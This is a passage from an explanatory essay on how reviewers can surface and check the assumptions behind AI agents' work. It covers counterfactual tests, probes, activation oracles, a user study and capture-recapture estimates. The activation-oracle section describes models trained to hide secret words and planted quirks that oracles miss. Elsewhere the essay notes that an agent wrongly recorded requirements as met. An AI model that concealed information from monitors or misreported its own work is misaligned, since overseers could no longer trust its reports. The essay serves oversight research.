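The same comparison could work for assumption logs. A tester could measure the effect of each assumption and count how often it appears in the agent's logs over several runs. But someone would have to identify the assumptions first. In Matton and colleagues' tests, a model could list the concepts because they were already in the question.

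### Resampling from one step of the reasoning

A researcher can also intervene partway through a run. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resamples from individual reasoning steps to find which ones affect the answer. In the sales example, the researcher would stop the agent just before it wrote "use sales_v2.xlsx", rerun it from that point 20 times, and compare the answers with those from runs that kept the sentence. If the agent sometimes picks another file and reports different growth, that step contains a consequential assumption.

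This kind of test doesn't need a candidate assumption, because the agent supplies the alternatives itself. Like repeated sampling, it therefore reveals nothing about the choice of file if the agent picks the same file all 20 times. It also can't isolate an assumption that no step expresses, such as ignoring inflation.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strongly written steps can affect an action. The agent, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. At some points in the model's reasoning, the researchers made it choose a direction immediately.

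One experiment added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if it had previously assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it would otherwise have taken, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, which is a good reason to include a control in any test that adds text.

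The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its decision explicitly, it did so a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled. If an agent settles on a file equally early, resampling from the sentence that announces the file would show little effect, even though the choice of file determines the answer. Researchers would need to resample from earlier steps as well.

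### An assumption can matter without being represented

None of these tests establishes what the model was computing in the original run. Two agents might both answer 15%. One has internal activity that distinguishes calendar years from financial years and favours calendar years. The other adds up January to December because the spreadsheet has those columns, and nothing in its activity corresponds to financial years. A counterfactual test could give the same two results, 18 out of 20 and 6 out of 20, for both agents.

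The opposite can also happen. An agent may represent the difference between the two kinds of year even when sales grew by 15% in both, and reversing the assumption would then leave the answer unchanged.

For a user deciding whether to trust the answer, the effect on the result matters more than what the model represented. Knowing what the model represented mainly helps to improve the log, because a better question can only bring out information that the model has.

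### Reading activations with a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from these activations. To build one, researchers record activations from many examples where they know the fact, train the classifier on most of the examples, and test it on the rest.

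Okcu and colleagues trained probes to detect the grid agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. For each layer, a probe read 8,640 numbers from three tokens, either at the end of the prompt or at the end of the reasoning. These are the percentages of correct predictions for situations left out of the probes' training data.

| Fact | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
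|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Door is open | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Exact position | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Position to within one square | 95.5 | 60.8 |

The prompt showed the whole grid and stated whether the agent had the key, so these results show that a probe can recover information given in the prompt. They don't test whether a probe can detect something the model assumed.

The researchers also measured how well the agent's actions fitted the state that the probes detected:

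belief–action gap = value of the best action given that state − value of the action taken

The value of an action is estimated from the agent's own past choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes had become less accurate. This estimate of value is rough, because in new situations it predicted only 45.2% of the actions the agent took after reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions.

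A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Okcu and colleagues found where in the activations a probe could predict how decided the model was, then edited the activations there to try to change the action. Pushing them towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision redirected the action in 20.8% of cases. They caution that other edits might work better.

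For the sales example, someone could train a probe on questions that specify a calendar or financial year, then apply it to the original question. A classifier with only those two options always outputs one of them, even if the model represents neither, so the training examples would have to include a third group in which the kind of year is irrelevant. A counterfactual test would still be needed to show whether the assumption affects the answer.

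### Asking an activation oracle

A probe detects only the property its makers trained it to detect. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so a reviewer could in principle ask, "What is the model assuming about the year?"

Researchers have tested oracles on models that hide a secret word. According to *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*, an oracle in the original research recovered 21% of the words, compared with 4% for the best other method. That oracle was built from an ordinary model and examined altered copies of it. Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) tested an oracle whose own base model already had the behaviour the oracle was supposed to find.

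The experiment used small models with a planted preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. One oracle was built from each kind of model, and a control from a model with neither trait. The detection scores below are approximate readings from a chart.

| Oracle built from | Models that prefer Italian food | Models fixated on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| A model with neither habit | 0.65 | 0.69 |
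| A model that prefers Italian food | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| A model fixated on submarines | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Each oracle largely missed the habit of the model it came from but could detect the other model's habit. A second experiment used 20 models with secret words. On prompts meant to draw out the word, an oracle built from an ordinary model recovered 10.0% of the words, while oracles built from the secret-keeping models recovered 3.1% of their own models' words.

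Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a reason. Part of a model's activity stays much the same from one prompt to the next, while another part varies with the topic. Training rewards the oracle for describing the part that varies, and no correct answer refers to the constant part. A preference present in every training example becomes part of the constant activity, so the oracle learns to leave it out.

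A default such as using MD5 could cause the same problem. If the habit comes from a model's early training, there may be no earlier version without it from which to build an oracle. The comparison is uncertain because the planted habits were deliberately strong, while the MD5 default may affect the activations only when the agent is working with passwords. In that case, a reviewer should take the activations from the moment the agent writes the hashing function, because none of the oracles recovered the secret word when the prompts were unrelated to it.

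Neither Okcu and colleagues' probes nor these oracles were tested on assumptions about a task. For now, a reviewer should treat any assumption read from the activations as a candidate to check with a counterfactual test.

### What each check requires

| Check | Requirements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Many runs and a way to compare their results | A choice that every run makes in the same way |
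| Two programs built to differ | A named open point and an input that separates them | A point that nobody names |
| Counterfactual test | A candidate assumption and repeated runs of both versions | Assumptions that matter only in combination |
| Resampling from a step | The full reasoning and a way to continue from the middle | An assumption that no step expresses |
| Probe | The model's activations and labelled examples | Anything outside its training labels |
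| Activation oracle | The model's activations, a trained oracle and a question | Habits of the model it was built from |

Recording activations normally requires the model's weights, so people who use a closed model through its maker's service can't run the last two checks themselves. They also can't resample from a step if they see only a summary of the reasoning. Repeated sampling and counterfactual tests work with any model.

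Both can take a lot of computing time for long tasks. Testing 30 assumptions with 20 runs each, plus 20 runs of the original task, takes 620 runs. At ten minutes a run, that is more than 100 hours of agent time, although many runs can happen at once. The reruns also need a safe copy of the agent's environment so that, for example, an agent that books a restaurant table doesn't make hundreds of real bookings.

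## How reviewers use assumption lists and combine checks

Few users would do 620 runs to check one answer. Most will read whatever list they have and decide within a few minutes whether to accept the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people make that decision in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a project of Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. Their final experiment showed reviewers a list of the agent's assumptions, so it provides direct evidence of how people use such lists, although the researchers wrote the lists themselves. The other evidence in this section comes from software inspection and intelligence analysis.

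### What people miss in a full record

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company gave it several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

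Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents can claim a different price. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

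The second assumption seems to have come from the website. The aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed they weren't residents. A children's museum in the same city lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed its visitors were residents.

Participants could look through the whole record, but they found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. So Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays in a second study, which also had twelve participants, eight of them from the first study. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

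| Display | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers (%) | Accuracy on all answers (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39 | 57 | 391 |
| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52 | 63 | 390 |
| Specification | Requirements, ticked if met, and a list of assumptions | 65 | 77 | 525 |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the specification's lead. The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a risk with any display that follows the agent's steps. Several participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant liked seeing that other options existed, because citations only let a reviewer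 check the path the agent had taken.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study built on the specification. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a copy of the ordinary interface and four with a new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The new interface kept the full record and added a list of requirements, a list of assumptions with brief explanations, and links from every entry to the relevant text and screenshots.

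The researchers wrote these lists by hand from the agent's trace. They copied some of the agent's errors, marking a requirement as met if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. A list written by the agent itself could be less complete, and the experiment didn't test how participants would use one.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
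| Correct judgments, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that effects on time and confidence are on the same scale. For two separate groups of answers:

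g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, and J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) corrects for the fact that this measure tends to come out too large in small samples. When participants caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds and J was 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (−41 / 62), or about −0.65. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the comparisons over all answers, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a paired version, because every participant tried both interfaces.

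The intervals are very wide. The one for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the one for catching errors faster includes zero. The clearest result is the rise in misplaced confidence, and its interval only just excludes zero. The formula also treats the answers as independent, although several came from the same people, and the groups being compared depend on which errors participants caught.

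Participants who saw the assumptions caught no more errors than those who didn't, but they were more confident about the ones they missed. The published averages for each group work out to 13 errors caught out of 24 with each interface. Across all 48 answers per interface, participants made 35 correct judgments with the ordinary interface and 37 with the new one, which showed the assumptions. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers, which nobody rejected with the new interface.

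The assumption list isn't necessarily to blame for this, because the new interface changed several things at once. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements raised participants' confidence, even where the agent hadn't met them. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Every task had a fixed right answer, so the study couldn't measure how much a list helps with a user's preferences. Three participants said they disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them in their own work.

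### What silence in a list means

Suppose the login system's assumption log has ten sensible entries but none about passwords. How strongly this suggests that the agent made no questionable choice about passwords depends on the log's recall, which is how often the agent records such choices when it makes them. A reviewer could easily treat the missing entry as proof, but it would be proof only if recall were perfect.

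Let p be the reviewer's estimate, before reading the log, of the chance that the work contains a certain kind of assumption, and let r be the log's recall for that kind. If the log never invents such an entry, then:

P(present, given that the log omits it) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the code contains a weak security default and the log's recall is 0.6, finding no mention of one in the log lowers the chance to 29%. With a recall of 0.1, which is plausible for habits the agent never treats as choices, the chance falls only to 47%. A reviewer who takes a missing entry as proof that the code has no weak default is assuming a recall of 1.

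Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't vary how complete their assumption lists were, so they have participants' remarks but no test of how completeness affects reviewers. One participant accepted a result after noting that the planning steps and requirements made sense, and that "The assumptions make sense to me as well." This person was judging the entries on the screen and couldn't tell from them whether any were missing. Two other participants were more careful, and suspected that the overview was leaving something out if a task came with few or no assumptions. A short list may therefore be safer than a long one with the same gaps, since the long one looks thorough.

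An incomplete list is still useful. With the ordinary interface, one participant had to read a lot to work out what the agent had assumed. The new interface showed directly that the agent had picked the most common of several dog breeds. A person who knows that the youth price is an estimate can look it up, but most people in the aquarium task never realized it was an estimate. The list gives a reviewer a starting point, and the main risk is that the reviewer checks nothing beyond it.

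Before opening the log, the reviewer can take the simple precaution of writing down a few points that the request left open. Another simple precaution is for the agent to record in the log which areas it did and did not examine, with entries such as "passwords: not examined". Participants in the second study valued similar information. One ranked the specification first because no other display showed what the agent had failed to find.

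### Combining two lists

A second assumption list fills some of the gaps in the agent's list, provided that its author hasn't seen the agent's. To combine the two, the reviewer decides which entries describe the same decision, keeps one copy of each, and records where it came from.

| Point | Agent's log | Outside reader's list | Next step for a public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashing | Not listed | MD5 | Replace it with bcrypt |
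| Session storage | Not listed | In memory | Ask whether the server ever restarts |
| Token expiry | After an hour | Never | Read the code |
| Failure policy | Bare exception | Bare exception | Check what the calling program expects |
| Lookup speed | Scans all entries | Not listed | Leave it |

If only the reader lists a choice, the agent may never have noticed it, or the reader may have invented it. An entry found only in the agent's log may come from the history of the run, which the finished code doesn't show. An assumption's presence on both lists is weak evidence that it is harmless, since both may contain only the obvious ones. The contradiction over token expiry is useful because it reveals a false entry that reviewers couldn't identify from the agent's log alone, and anyone can settle it by opening the file.

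### Estimating what both lists missed

The formula for estimating how many items two people's lists both missed also applies to the agent's list and an outside reader's. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them. If half of the animals they catch on a second day have marks, they probably marked about half of the population on the first day. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues credit Eick and colleagues with first using the method in software inspection, where several people search a document separately for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates that first use to 1992.

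If the agent's list has a entries, the reader's has b, and m appear on both, the estimated total is again:

N = ab / m

Suppose the agent lists 12 assumptions and the reader lists 15, with 9 in common. The agent found 9 of the reader's 15, or 60%. If its 12 entries are also 60% of all the assumptions, there are 20 in total. The combined list has 12 + 15 − 9 = 18, so about two assumptions are missing from both lists.

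The formula requires independent lists, but it also requires every assumption to be equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose the work contains 30 assumptions, and ten of them are defaults like MD5 that neither model questions. Of the other 20, the agent finds 60% and the reader 75%, which again gives 12 and 15 entries, and by chance they share 45%, or 9. The reviewer sees the same numbers and gets the same estimate of 20, but twelve assumptions are missing instead of two, because the formula estimates only how many assumptions these two models could have found.

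Matching errors, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If the reviewer fails to recognise two of the nine shared entries because they are worded differently, m falls to 7 and the estimate rises to 26. Invented entries also raise it, and so does having the agent list choices from the run while the reader lists choices in the code.

Software researchers have tested capture-recapture on defects for decades, with mixed results. Briand and colleagues compared its estimates with the known defects in requirements documents inspected by NASA professionals, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based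 on experience.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied the smallest case, with only two inspectors, and were more optimistic. They judged the estimate partly by the resulting decision about whether to inspect the document again. They found that a version allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never inspecting again. The two findings are compatible, because an estimate can be far off and still correctly indicate that defects remain.

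All of these studies counted defects in documents, so the example with 20 assumptions illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works on assumption logs. If the estimate is well above the number of assumptions on the combined list, a reviewer has reason to look for more, but a close match does not justify ending the search.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts faced the same problem long before anyone used AI agents. They work from incomplete information and may not notice what they have taken for granted. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents its techniques as ways to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The key assumptions check is the technique closest to an assumption log. Artner, Girven and Bruce define it in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as a systematic effort to make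 explicit and question the assumptions behind an analyst's reasoning.

According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, analysts first write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and challenge each one. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but analysts can also run it before they finalise a judgment or when a group has worked on a problem long enough to become set in its views.

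An agent's user could adopt the timing as well as the steps, asking for assumptions when the agent presents its plan and correcting them before the agent builds on them. The user would still need a later check, because many of the agent's choices arise only during the work, as when it can't find the youth price.

As a precedent, the check shows only that such a procedure is workable. Artner and colleagues found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to measure whether structured techniques improved their analysis. Many analysts considered the techniques too slow, and the few experiments had mixed results. One method for comparing hypotheses reduced bias only in participants with no professional background in intelligence. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred, which resembles the effect of the new interface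 on missed errors. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but this may reflect the kind of analyst who chooses to use them. The report also warns against letting the techniques become box-checking exercises. An agent that attaches the same five assumptions to every task would be an example.

### A working order

The cheapest checks should come first, and the expensive ones should go to assumptions that could do real damage.

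1. Collect the agent's list. This takes one extra request, and the action log supplies evidence for some of the entries.
2. Get a second list from a person or a different model that sees the request and the finished work but not the agent's list.
3. Combine the lists and settle any contradictions by looking at the work.
4. Rank the entries by consequence.
5. Ask about, look up or test the few at the top.

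For the fourth step, *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to examining one's own assumptions, offers a useful first pass, which is to drop any assumption if it would make little difference were the opposite true. The remaining assumptions go on a grid of impact against plausibility. The guide treats plausible, high-impact assumptions as the most crucial because it aims to find what supports a person's present behaviour. Someone reviewing an agent's work should instead prioritise high-impact assumptions that are likely to be wrong, in line with Dewar's distinction between load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions.

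When rough numbers are available, they give an order directly:

expected loss = chance that the assumption is wrong × cost if it is wrong

If there is a 40% chance that the shop owner who asked about last year's sales meant the financial year, and a wrong figure would take two hours to correct, the expected loss is 48 minutes. Asking would take about one minute of the owner's time. If there is a 5% chance that the two totals treat refunds differently, and that mistake would also take two hours to correct, the expected loss is 6 minutes, which may still justify a quick look at the accounts. These inputs are guesses, and the agent shouldn't supply them alone, since it may mistake its own habits for safe choices.

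The right check depends on the kind of assumption. Only users can say what they want, so it is usually best to ask them. Participants in the first study asked to get all their questions in one interruption. A search is the better way to check a fact, such as whether a newer spreadsheet exists. Counterfactual tests are most useful when nobody can tell whether an assumption affects the result, since running the task both ways may show that it makes too little difference to ask about. These tests can show that the choice of year changes the growth figure, but not which year the owner had in mind.

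The number of checks a reviewer needs depends on the task. For a restaurant booking, the agent's own list and one question about the branch are probably enough. For a login system on a public website, a second list is worth the small extra effort even if the first looks complete, and the reviewer should read the code that handles passwords even if neither list mentions it.
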